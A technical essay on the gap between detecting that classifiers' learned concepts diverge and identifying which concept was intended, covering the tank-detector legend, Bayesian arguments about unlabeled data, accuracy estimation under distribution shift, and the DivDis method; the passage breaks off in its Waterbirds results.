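# Detecting that concepts diverge versus identifying which concept was intended

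## Two questions raised by an ambiguous training set

A classifier is a program that learns to label inputs, such as photographs, from examples that people have labeled. If two rules give the same answer on every example, a classifier can learn either one and score perfectly, and its makers may not discover which one it learned until they put it to use.

The usual illustration is a story about tanks. As the story goes, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot tanks among trees. Researchers photographed woods with tanks in them on a sunny day and the same woods without tanks on a cloudy day. The network classified all of these pictures correctly, including those kept out of training. It then failed on a new set of pictures because it had learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones.

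This almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story going back to 1992, finds no primary source and many contradictions. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, whose 1992 article established the story in print, put the tanks in sunshine. Others put them under cloud, and Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. Even writers who cite the Dreyfus article change the details. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) moves the tanks to the cloudy day, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) has the network distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The most likely source is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s that the speaker's tank detector had only learned to tell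 bright from dim, though nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

Whether or not the tank story is true, the photographs raise two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the rules that fit the labels would label new photographs differently. The second is which rule the people who supplied the labels meant. One new picture of a tank under an overcast sky is enough to settle the first question, since "tank" and "sunny" give it different labels. But the picture is no evidence that the Army wanted a tank detector. A weather service wanting a sunshine detector could have supplied exactly the same labeled photographs, and the network that failed the Army would have worked well for that purpose. The Dreyfus article comes close to this point when it says that a network that generalizes in an unexpected way could equally be described as "acting on a different definition of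 'type'" all along.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, made the story real. They collected images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and fine-tuned an existing image model on them until it separated the two sets perfectly. Then they ran it on unlabeled images in which brightness and tanks no longer went together so closely. In a random sample of 30, the end of the ranking that should have held the tanks held more pictures without one. Their algorithm used the unlabeled images to find a second rule that also fit the original labels, and picked out the images on which the two rules clashed most. According to Leask and colleagues, a look at the two most extreme images is enough to see that the second rule is the right one. It is enough for a person who already knows that the job was to find tanks. The algorithm supplied the pair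 of rules, and the viewer supplied the choice. (The post is a demonstration and no more than that; it leaves the workings of the algorithm to a later paper.)

### Four groups of photographs

Four terms help keep the two questions apart. A *concept* is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as "this photograph contains a tank". The *intended concept* is the one the people who supplied the labels wanted the system to learn. *Source data* are the labeled training examples. *Target data* are inputs from the situation where the system will be used, and they are unlabeled unless someone adds labels.

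With two concepts in play, every photograph falls into one of four groups. The last column supposes a target set of 1,000 photographs.

| Group | Label under "tank" | Label under "sunny" | Source data | Target data (no labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny | yes | yes | present, with the label "yes" | 350 |
| Tank, overcast | yes | no | none | 150 |
| No tank, sunny | no | yes | none | 100 |
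| No tank, overcast | no | no | present, with the label "no" | 400 |

All the labels are in the first and last rows, where the concepts agree. This is *complete correlation*, meaning that two concepts give the same label on every source example. The source labels therefore cannot separate them, and ten thousand more photographs of tanks in sunshine would not help. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on misleading correlations deals with an easier case, in which the correlation is incomplete and a few labeled examples break it. For example, a few photographs of tanks under overcast skies, labeled "yes", would count against "sunny", and a training method can give them extra weight.

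The two middle rows contain the *disagreement inputs*, the target inputs to which the concepts give different labels. Their share of the target data is the *mix rate*, here 250 out of 1,000, or 0.25. (Some papers report the complement, 0.75, as the "spurious ratio".) At a mix rate of zero, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the target data stay that way, but no method can detect it from those data. At a mix rate of one, the concepts disagree on every target input.

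Real training sets usually fit more than two concepts. The tank photographs also fit "bright picture", which differs from "sunny" on a photograph taken at dusk under a clear sky. When there are more than two concepts, Daniels and colleagues count an input towards the mix rate if at least two of the concepts classify it differently.

A trained classifier that fits the source data is a *candidate*, since it may express any of these concepts. *Detection* means finding candidates that disagree on target data. *Identification* means deciding which candidate expresses the intended concept.

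### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Detecting that concepts diverge resembles out-of-distribution detection, the better-known task of noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Writers on AI safety have often treated the two as nearly the same. Taylor and colleagues, for example, consider the underlying technical challenge to be the same. *Ambiguity Detection*, a proposal for cautious classifiers, aims to build systems that reliably answer "I don't know" far from their training data. Its method is to shrink the region of inputs to which a classifier gives a definite label.

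The tank photographs show why the tasks differ. A tank in a desert at noon looks nothing like the training woods, yet "tank" and "sunny" both label it "yes". A tank in woods and under a grey sky like those in the training photographs looks ordinary, but "tank" labels it "yes" and "sunny" labels it "no". A classifier that withholds its answer whenever an input looks strange would do so needlessly for the desert photograph and might still answer for the one of the grey woods.

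The tasks do overlap in one direction. When the concepts are completely correlated, they agree on every source example, so an input on which they disagree must differ from all of those examples, if only by combining a tank with a cloud for the first time. Ambiguity therefore involves some novelty, but most novel inputs do not separate the concepts, and the novelty in those that do may be too slight for a general-purpose novelty measure to detect.

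Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give evidence that common measures miss even large differences from the training data. They argue that uncertainty about the right label is separate from uncertainty about whether an input comes from the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane with full confidence if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. A classifier can also be unsure about familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard method, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, scored 0.537 at telling the dogs apart from the training classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The network had not learned the features that distinguish a dog from a cat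 because it had never needed them.

A more direct approach is to look for disagreement itself. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) do this in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, noting that a change in the inputs "is not always harmful". Their test takes a classifier already in use and a small batch of new inputs. It trains further classifiers to match the original on the training data and contradict it as often as possible on the batch. Contradicting the entire batch counts for less than agreeing on one more training example. For comparison, the test trains the same kind of classifier to contradict the original on held-out inputs from the training distribution. If contradiction is much easier on the new batch, the training data don't determine how to classify those inputs, and the test raises an alarm. If the inputs have changed only in ways that the original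 classifier's training already covers, the new classifiers should still agree with it.

Ginsberg and colleagues report that the test works with as few as ten new inputs. They also prove that a sufficiently reliable excess of disagreement on new inputs implies a change in distribution, which fits the one-way overlap above. An operator can use the test to decide when to stop using a model and retrain it. The test doesn't answer the second question, which of the disagreeing classifiers learned the intended concept, and it wasn't designed to.

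### From ambiguous inductions to concept extrapolation

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, developed the proposal that a learning system should find such ambiguities and refer them to people. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described systems that would identify dimensions along which the training set gives no information and ask their operators about them. They worried that a system learning human values from examples of happy people might build simple animatronics that mimic happiness.

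Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, describes how a person who looked at the tank photographs might see several categories that someone could be pointing at, and ask "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" If words failed, the person could produce new pictures that told the categories apart. Yudkowsky wanted an algorithm that would likewise detect when several fairly simple boundaries separate the data, even when one is much simpler than the rest, and then check with the user. The user has to decide because "the necessary data for an automatic resolution isn't there".

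Yudkowsky distinguished this from the ordinary practice of asking people to label borderline cases. Suppose a system settles on brightness, the simplest concept, and asks its user to label fields of random pixels at medium brightness. The user marks them all "not tanks". These labels refine the system's brightness threshold, but brightness is still not what the original labels meant. Asking a human helps identify the intended concept only when the rival concepts would give different answers. Taylor and colleagues describe a useful query in their Soviet-and-American version of the story. The system picks out an American tank on a sunny day, and the user's label rules out the brightness hypothesis.

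One reader of Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* doubted that this was a problem of induction. The reader argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict which of two proposed classifications a human would choose, so the real difficulty is getting the system to care. Another commenter replied that a system still learning what a "user" is, or wants, cannot use that knowledge. The first reader's objection is a good one for systems that already know a lot about people. But such a system would be predicting the human's answer from knowledge of humans that no set of tank pictures contains, so the photographs alone would still not identify the intended concept.

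Soares raised a more practical difficulty, which is that training data leave an enormous number of dimensions open, and most of them are of no interest to anyone. Detection alone doesn't rank these ambiguities, so a system learning what people value might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after its programmers had lost interest.

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) describes a formal version of the problem, "Knows What It Knows" learning. For each new input, the learner either gives an answer or declares the input ambiguous and sees a label. It fails if an answer is too far from the truth. The learner keeps every model that has done well so far and declares ambiguity when these models differ by more than a set margin. It therefore detects divergence by comparing models and uses the label to identify the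 intended concept. A learner can succeed with high probability, without asking for labels too often, if the possible models form a small finite set or a simple linear family. The true model must also be among them, which is a strong assumption outside toy problems.

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on the problem at the company Aligned AI, approached it differently, calling it "model splintering". In a later post with Rebecca Gorman, he defined this as what happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another. The remedy is concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept to the new model. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) add in *Concept Extrapolation* that the extension to the more general context must be safe. The AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives two examples: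 what happens to the concept of "mass" once one learns special relativity, and whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

These examples are harder than the tank story in one respect. The Army in that story knew that it wanted to detect tanks. A physicist in 1850 had no opinion on which relativistic quantity "mass" referred to, and people may have no settled view about the sausage either. In such cases there may be no intended concept to identify, and a person who says which concept was intended is partly making a decision.

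Daniels and colleagues set this complication aside in their formal definition by assuming a human concept that already assigns a label to every possible input. Labeled examples come from a source distribution, where the labels match the concept perfectly. Unlabeled inputs come from a target distribution. Concept extrapolation is the problem of using only these two sets to produce a classifier that reproduces the concept on the target distribution. The error is the expected share of target inputs on which the classifier's most probable label differs from the concept's.

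When the concepts are completely correlated, however, this problem has no determinate answer. Daniels and colleagues call identifying the intended concept "fundamentally underspecified" in that case and pursue an intermediate goal, diverse generalization. They train a set of classifiers, one for each correlated concept, without knowing which classifier corresponds to which concept. Picking out the desired classifier then requires a small amount of labeled target data, which the definition of concept extrapolation does not allow.

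## Why unlabeled inputs cannot choose between concepts on their own

The need for labels may seem surprising, since a million target photographs hold far more information than a handful of labels. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why most of that information is beside the point. Let c be a concept, S the labeled source data and U the unlabeled target inputs. An observer starts with a prior probability P(c) that c is the intended concept. If S and U are independent once the concept is fixed, then after seeing both,

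P(c | S, U) ∝ P(c) × P(S | c) × P(U | c)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(S | c) is the probability of getting those labeled examples if c is the intended concept, and P(U | c) is the probability of getting those unlabeled inputs. Dividing the formula for "tank" by the formula for "sunny" gives the odds between them:

P(tank | S, U) / P(sunny | S, U) = [P(tank) / P(sunny)] × [P(S | tank) / P(S | sunny)] × [P(U | tank) / P(U | sunny)]

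When the concepts are completely correlated, they fit S equally well, so the likelihood ratio for S is 1. If the same target photographs would have arrived whichever concept the Army had in mind, the likelihood ratio for U is also 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, however large U is.

Suppose the Army meant "tank", but an observer who favors simple rules starts out thinking "sunny" is nine times as likely as "tank". An annotator who is right 95% of the time then labels some target photographs.

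| Evidence so far | Odds, tank to sunny | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Plus a million unlabeled photographs | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Plus a label on a tank in sunshine | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| Plus the label "yes" on a tank under cloud | 19 to 9 | 0.68 |
| Plus a second, independent "yes" on a tank under cloud | 361 to 9 | 0.98 |

The label "yes" on a tank under cloud has probability 0.95 if the concept is "tank" and 0.05 if it is "sunny", so it multiplies the odds in favor of "tank" by 19. A label on a tank in sunshine leaves the odds unchanged, because "yes" is equally likely under both concepts. A second label on a cloudy tank multiplies the odds by 19 again only if its chance of error is independent of the first label's. An annotator who has misunderstood the task and is marking sunny pictures will make the same mistake every time.

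The unlabeled photographs still have a use, because they include the cloudy tanks that are worth asking about.

Seeger's *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models* presents a general form of this old machine learning argument. It uses one set of parameters for how labels depend on inputs and another for how the inputs are distributed. If the two sets are independent in the prior, they remain independent after any amount of data, so even knowing the input distribution exactly doesn't change beliefs about the labels. Seeger notes that researchers often see this as an advantage, since a classifier built this way doesn't depend on getting the input distribution right, but doubts that the independence is believable for every real task.

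### When unlabeled inputs do favor a concept

The odds stay the same only if P(U | c) is equal for both concepts, and sometimes it isn't. An army and a weather service would probably not point their cameras at the same things. If the target photographs all come from a camera overlooking a border road, "tank" becomes more likely. But somebody chose the camera's position only once, so a million photographs from it provide little more evidence about that choice than the first hundred. The inference also depends on the observer's prior view of what armies and weather services tend to photograph.

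Semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, uses more systematic assumptions to link inputs to concepts. The best known is the cluster assumption, that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. A closely related assumption, low-density separation, is that the boundary between labels lies where inputs are rare. An observer who accepts either assumption should consider a candidate less likely if its boundary runs through the middle of a dense cluster of target photographs.

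Whether the cluster assumption helps to choose between "tank" and "sunny" depends on how the photographs cluster. If they form four clusters, one for each combination of tank and weather, both concepts have boundaries that pass between clusters. The assumption then counts against an odd rule that cuts through a cluster, but it doesn't favor "tank" over "sunny" or the reverse. Daniels and colleagues use low-density separation in roughly this way. They assume that human concepts have their boundaries in sparse regions, and use this to steer candidates towards concepts that a person would recognize. But if the weather dominates the pictures, the photographs may form only two clusters, sunny and cloudy, and the assumption would then favor the wrong concept.

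*A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods* (Seeger, 2009) describes an analysis in which Castelli and Cover assume that unlimited unlabeled inputs reveal exactly how the inputs of each class are distributed. Only a few labels are then needed to determine which class gets which name. Seeger calls these conditions fairly unrealistic. A method that relied on them could divide the tank photographs into a sunny class and a cloudy class, take the names "yes" and "no" from the source labels, and assign very high confidence to the wrong concept.

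Seeger points out that more unlabeled data can make such a mistake worse. Suppose a faulty model of the inputs makes each photograph 1% more probable under "sunny" than under "tank". After 1,000 photographs, starting odds of 9 to 1 for "sunny" grow to about 189,000 to 1, and reversing them takes five labels of the kind in the table. After a million photographs, reversing them takes more than 3,000 labels.

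Blum and Mitchell's co-training method relies on an assumption to rule out concepts using unlabeled inputs. It applies to inputs with two parts, such as a web page's own text and the text of links to it, and assumes that either part is enough to classify the page. If a rule for one part contradicts a rule for the other on any page that actually occurs, the learner can discard that pair of rules without seeing a label. Seeger shows that this amounts to Bayesian inference with a prior that gives such pairs zero probability.

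Now suppose that every photograph of the woods, in both the source and target data, comes with a sound recording. Tanks make engine noise whatever the weather, so the unlabeled pairs rule out "sunny". If each photograph came with a temperature reading instead, the pairs might well rule out "tank". The unlabeled data help rule out a concept in both cases, but someone has already chosen between the concepts by picking the second instrument and assuming that the intended concept would show up on it.

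#### Causes and effects

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use cause and effect to explain when unlabeled inputs can help. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect is independent of how the cause is distributed.

If the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs contains no information about the rule from input to label, and semi-supervised learning is "pointless". If the label causes the input, the distribution of inputs depends on both the labels and the mechanism that turns labels into inputs, so it can contain information about the rule. Schölkopf and colleagues give handwritten digits as an example of the second case, because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image. They also treat the cluster assumption and low-density separation as links between the distribution of inputs and the labeling rule.

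Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing other researchers' published results. In 26 classification datasets, unlabeled data did not significantly reduce the error in the three where the inputs mainly caused the label, but did help in several where the label caused an input or shared a hidden cause with one. In a set of regression problems, unlabeled data reduced the error in all seven where the target caused some of the inputs (p = 0.0156, the lowest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven cases). It usually helped little in the nine where the inputs caused the target (p = 0.65). The pattern fits the theory, but the samples are small, and Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the classification datasets by their own judgment, which they call subjective. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) later reported the same pattern in language tasks, based on a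 decipherment experiment and a survey of published results. Even when the label causes the inputs, the theory does not guarantee that unlabeled data will help. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) restates it as saying that the inputs "may" share information with the rule, and provably do in some cases.

This theory doesn't settle whether the Army's detector should detect tanks or sunshine, because it concerns how well unlabeled inputs can help to predict a label that is already given. Tanks and sunshine both cause some of the pixels in the photographs, so unlabeled inputs could help to predict either one. Someone could add the premise that the intended concept is a physical object in the scene, which would favor "tank". But that premise is about what armies want, and photographs of woods are no evidence for it.

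### Estimating accuracy without target labels

Unlabeled inputs alone also cannot show how accurate a classifier is. Suppose the Army's network has learned "sunny". It classifies all 1,000 target photographs correctly if the intended concept is "sunny", but only 750 if the intended concept is "tank". Determining which figure is correct would require knowing which concept was intended, and the unlabeled photographs do not provide that information.

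Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even when the labeled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs are fully known, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if they, together with assumptions about how the data have shifted, also determine the correct labels on the target. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

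They also show, using two overlapping bell curves, that no method can be right under every kind of shift. A hypothetical medical test illustrates the same point. In the source data, half of the patients are ill, and the test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. A classifier that follows the test is wrong 20% of the time. In a new town, 84% of patients test positive. Each test result may still mean the same chance of illness as before, which is called covariate shift, and the error is then 23%. Or illness may have become more common while the test responds to ill and healthy people as before, which is called label shift, and the error is then 12%. The test results in the new town are the same in both cases, so even an unlimited number of them cannot show which error rate is correct.

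Assuming covariate shift would not settle the tank case either. Garg and colleagues' definition requires every kind of input in the target data to also occur in the source data, and the source data contains no tanks under cloud.

Garg and colleagues nonetheless propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data, then predicts that target inputs above the threshold will be classified correctly. In their experiments, its accuracy estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they state that it must fail on some shifts. A network that has learned "sunny" may be just as confident about tanks on cloudy days as about tanks on sunny days. If so, the method would predict high accuracy for the Army too.

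Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, extend the impossibility to classifiers that can return several labels when unsure. The returned set must include the right label at a specified rate for every class. They construct two situations with the same source data and target inputs but different hidden target labels. Without target labels, any method that meets the required rates in both situations must return needlessly large sets in one of them. For a tank under cloud, for example, the safe answer is to return both "yes" and "no". They stress that the result covers unrestricted shifts. Assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift can avoid it, because fewer situations then fit the observations.

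A restricted family of shifts may still be too large. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, considers a method that picks a shift from such a family by matching the target inputs, but two shifts in the family can produce exactly the same inputs. Designers often add a penalty that favors small or simple shifts, but Choi writes that a penalty "can select one solution, but cannot supply the missing information". In Choi's experiments, using the fitted shift to adjust the predictions as well made the prediction sets about 30% shorter when the family was right and the inputs were informative. In other tests, the same adjustment made the sets miss the true answer too often. Choi says that telling these cases apart using source labels and target inputs is an open problem.

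*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves a similar limit for an evaluator with more power, including the ability to run the model on extra inputs. If more than one concept fits the labeled examples, no number of unlabeled inputs can shrink the evaluator's error to zero. The proof uses a learner that picks at random among the concepts that fit the labels. The learner's error is zero only if it picks the right concept, but the evaluator observes the same thing whichever concept it picks.

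Talwar also proves that, for some well-structured classes of concepts, an evaluator can combine labels with unlabeled inputs to estimate a model's error closely. This requires enough labels, relative to the richness of the class, to identify the concept, and the labels must come from the same distribution as the unlabeled inputs. The Army's source labels fail the second condition no matter how many there are.

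### Certificates and bounds

Other positive results avoid the impossibility by letting the learner decline to answer in hard cases. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the learner runs a test that compares labeled training data with unlabeled new inputs. If the test passes, the classifier is guaranteed to have low error on the new inputs. The test must also pass, with high probability, when the distribution of inputs has not changed, so it can't reject everything. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) gives such tests for a range of well-studied function classes, with no assumption about the distribution of the new inputs.

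These tests can certify that an ambiguity is harmless, but when it is harmful, they cannot determine which concept was intended. On each disagreement input, a classifier's answer is wrong under one of the two concepts, so its error rates under the two concepts add up to at least the mix rate. With a mix rate of 0.25, every classifier is wrong at least 12.5% of the time under "tank" or under "sunny". If the function class contains both concepts, a sound test that guarantees an error below 12.5% must reject.

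Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, calculate a worst case instead. Like Ginsberg and colleagues, they train a second classifier, the critic, to disagree with the first on target data but not on source data. The first classifier's source error, plus the disagreement rate on target data minus the rate on source data, gives an upper limit on its target error, apart from a correction for sample size. If the first classifier has learned "sunny" and the critic learns "tank", the limit is 25%.

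Rosenfeld and Garg say that bounding error under a shift is impossible without assumptions, and they assume a prior over concepts. If every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels would give the classifier a low target error, they think it more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complex. They therefore restrict the critic to simple, linear rules on the first network's internal features.

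In tests on 11 image datasets, the main version of Rosenfeld and Garg's limit held in 99% of cases. Four earlier methods, including average thresholded confidence, gave an error estimate at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases, though their designers had aimed for accuracy rather than safe limits. Making the limit safe also made it less precise. It was off by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the best of the four. For networks trained to make source and target inputs look alike, the limit held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such training tends to remove the features that a critic uses. The Army's network could have a milder form of this problem, since a linear critic has little chance of finding "tank" if the network never learned to represent tanks.

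Two newer papers show the role of outside information. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) derives a formula for a model's error in a new population when the source labels are also selectively recorded. The formula assumes covariate shift, which the paper acknowledges is "not directly testable from observable data". *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing estimators are unreliable under shift because they take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, and it proposes using a second, general-purpose model as well. The second model could help with the tanks if its training had taught it which concepts people usually mean, but that help would come from its training, not from the target photographs.

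### Disagreement that means nothing

Detection needs assumptions as well. A search for a disagreeing classifier can fail even when one exists, because researchers cannot optimize disagreement directly and must train on a smoother substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that a classifier can do as well as possible on the substitutes used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues, yet still disagree less than it could. Their own substitute found more disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tried. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that the concepts agree.

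Finding functions that fit the source labels but disagree on new inputs can be just as misleading, because the disagreement may not reflect different concepts. If the class of functions is flexible enough, then for each of the 2^1000 ways of labeling 1,000 new photographs, it contains a function that produces those labels and fits all the source labels. Almost all of these functions match no meaningful concept. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the extreme case of a classifier and an "adversary" that relies on the same features but gives the opposite answer on every target input.

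Researchers have tried several ways to exclude such pairs. Lee and colleagues train their candidates to make statistically independent predictions on the target data, so that training does not reward reversing an answer. But real concepts need not be independent. Of the 1,000 target photographs, 350 show a tank in sunshine, whereas independence would give 225. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, also require independence, and they keep their models aligned with the patterns of variation in real data so that the models differ in meaningful features. Daniels and colleagues want candidates to disagree on only some of the target inputs, because "artificial" disagreement would extend to photographs on which the human concepts agree.

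Ginsberg and colleagues compare new inputs with familiar ones, which removes disagreement that a classifier could produce on any inputs, but not all meaningless disagreement. Suppose the target photographs come from a new camera with a slightly different grain. A flexible classifier could learn to answer "sunny" correctly on the old camera's pictures and reverse its answer whenever it detects the new camera's grain. It would then fit every source label and contradict the original network on every target photograph, solely because of the change in camera.

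## DivDis: choosing with a few labels or by inspection

Lee and colleagues posted DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", in 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023. The diversify stage detects that concepts diverge by training several candidates on labeled source data and unlabeled target data. The disambiguate stage identifies the intended concept by picking one candidate, using information that neither dataset contains.

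Lee and colleagues' running example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Every cow in the source data stands on grass and every camel on sand, so "which animal" and "which background" fit the labels equally well. If the target data include a cow in a desert, the photograph alone is enough to make two candidate classifiers disagree, with one following the animal and the other the background, but choosing between them requires the photograph's label. Lee and colleagues write that the disambiguate stage "requires information beyond what was used in the first stage".

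### Training heads to disagree

The candidates in DivDis are *heads*, separate output layers on one shared network. The shared network turns an image into features, and each head turns those features into a label. Training minimizes a sum of three terms.

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, computed on the source data. It is high when a head gives a low probability to the correct label. All the heads have to keep it low, so they all fit the source labels.

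The second term is a penalty on the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the target data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. For heads i and j it is

MI(i, j) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target inputs that head i labels a and head j labels b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head on its own. The sum runs over all pairs of labels. (In practice, DivDis computes the shares from the heads' predicted probabilities in each training batch.) Take 100 target photographs and two heads that each answer "cow" half the time:

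| Relation between the heads | Both "cow" | "Cow", "camel" | "Camel", "cow" | Both "camel" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Always opposite answers | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Independent answers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The middle row is the "adversary", a classifier that reverses another classifier's answers. A simple reward for opposite answers would favor it most, but the mutual-information penalty is as high for it as for an exact copy.

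DivDis is limited by its assumption that the concepts are independent, which the tank photographs violate. Heads that had learned "tank" and "sunny" perfectly would still incur a penalty of 0.13 on these photographs. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible penalty only if the concepts are independent on the target data.

A head can also escape the penalty by giving every target photograph the same label, since a constant answer reveals nothing about any other. A flexible network can do this and still fit the source labels. Lee and colleagues therefore add an optional third term, a regularizer, which penalizes a head if its overall proportions of "cow" and "camel" on the target data stray from proportions set in advance. They suggest the source proportions when there is reason to expect the two datasets to be similar. The full loss is

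cross-entropy + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × regularizer

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

In a test with points on a plane, the two heads started out nearly identical. For about the first 100 training steps, they learned to fit the source labels, and the mutual information between them rose. Then the mutual information fell, and one head came to use the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical.

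The target data also limit which ambiguities count. Lee and colleagues formally define two functions that fit the source labels as equivalent if they agree on every target input. This partly addresses Soares's worry about endless ambiguities that interest no one, because a difference that never shows up in the target data is ignored. The remaining differences may still outnumber the heads, and the user has to choose the number of heads before training.

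Even with the right number of heads, training may not find every concept. Lee and colleagues tried four heads on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the source data, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. The best head for each concept scored 99.4% on the digit, 75.1% on the house number, 66.1% on the clothing and 53.4% on the photograph, where guessing gives 50%. The photograph was learnable, since the paper's upper bound for it was 68.7%. But a user who wanted the photograph classifier would have found no head much better than guessing, however many labels they collected.

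### How many labels the choice takes

Lee and colleagues describe two ways to use labels to choose a head. In *active querying*, DivDis adds up the differences between the heads' predictions for each target input, and a person labels the inputs with the highest totals. DivDis then selects the head that gets the most of these labels right. The default is two heads and 16 labels. In *random querying*, the person labels a random sample of target inputs, which they can do before training. Random querying uses more labels because the heads agree on many of the sampled inputs.

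The paper derives a number of random labels that is sure to be enough. Let the N heads have true error rates l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ … ≤ l_N on the target data, and let Δ = l₂ − l₁ be the gap between the best head and the runner-up. After m random labels, each head has an observed error rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often an observed rate is far from the true one:

P(observed and true rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

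Now set ε to Δ/2. If every observed rate is within Δ/2 of the truth, the best head's observed rate is at most l₁ + Δ/2. Every other head's is at least l₂ − Δ/2, which is the same number. The best head therefore wins, barring an exact tie. A wrong choice requires at least one of the N rates to be off by Δ/2 or more, and the chance of that is at most N times the limit for a single head:

P(wrong head) ≤ 2N exp(−mΔ²/2)

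(The published proof describes this inclusion the wrong way round, but the result is correct.) Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable risk of a wrong choice, and solving for m gives

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

with natural logarithms. For two heads and δ = 0.05, this is 36 labels if Δ is 0.5 and 877 if Δ is 0.1. The number of heads matters much less than the gap. With 20 heads and a gap of 0.5, the bound rises only from 36 to 54.

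The formula allows for heads that make mistakes anywhere in the target data. Far fewer labels are enough if one head matches the intended concept exactly and the other matches its rival. The rival head is then wrong only on the disagreement inputs, so Δ equals the mix rate. One correct label on a disagreement input identifies the intended head, so a random sample only has to include one such input. At a mix rate of r, the chance that m random labels include none is (1 − r)^m. At a mix rate of 0.1, this chance first falls below 5% at 29 labels.

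| Mix rate | Labels from the general bound | Random labels, perfect heads | Labels on chosen disagreement inputs, perfect heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 141 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 87,641 | 299 | 1 |

The last two columns assume error-free labels. An annotator who is right 95% of the time would pick the wrong head 5% of the time with one label, and about 0.7% of the time with a majority vote of three labels, if the errors are independent.

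Active querying has no such guarantee for imperfect heads, because the labeled inputs are not a random sample. A head could be right on the 16 inputs with the greatest disagreement and wrong on most of the others where the heads differ. Both kinds of querying can only choose among the heads that training produced.

### Results on completely correlated data

The main experiments use Waterbirds, a collection of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The birds usually match their backgrounds, but 240 of the 4,795 training images are exceptions. Lee and colleagues removed these, so that "waterbird" and "water background" were completely correlated, and used the original validation images as unlabeled target data. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a classifier handles worst, so a classifier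 that labeled every image by its background would score zero.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training, one network | 7.0% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble of two, with DivDis's selection step | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

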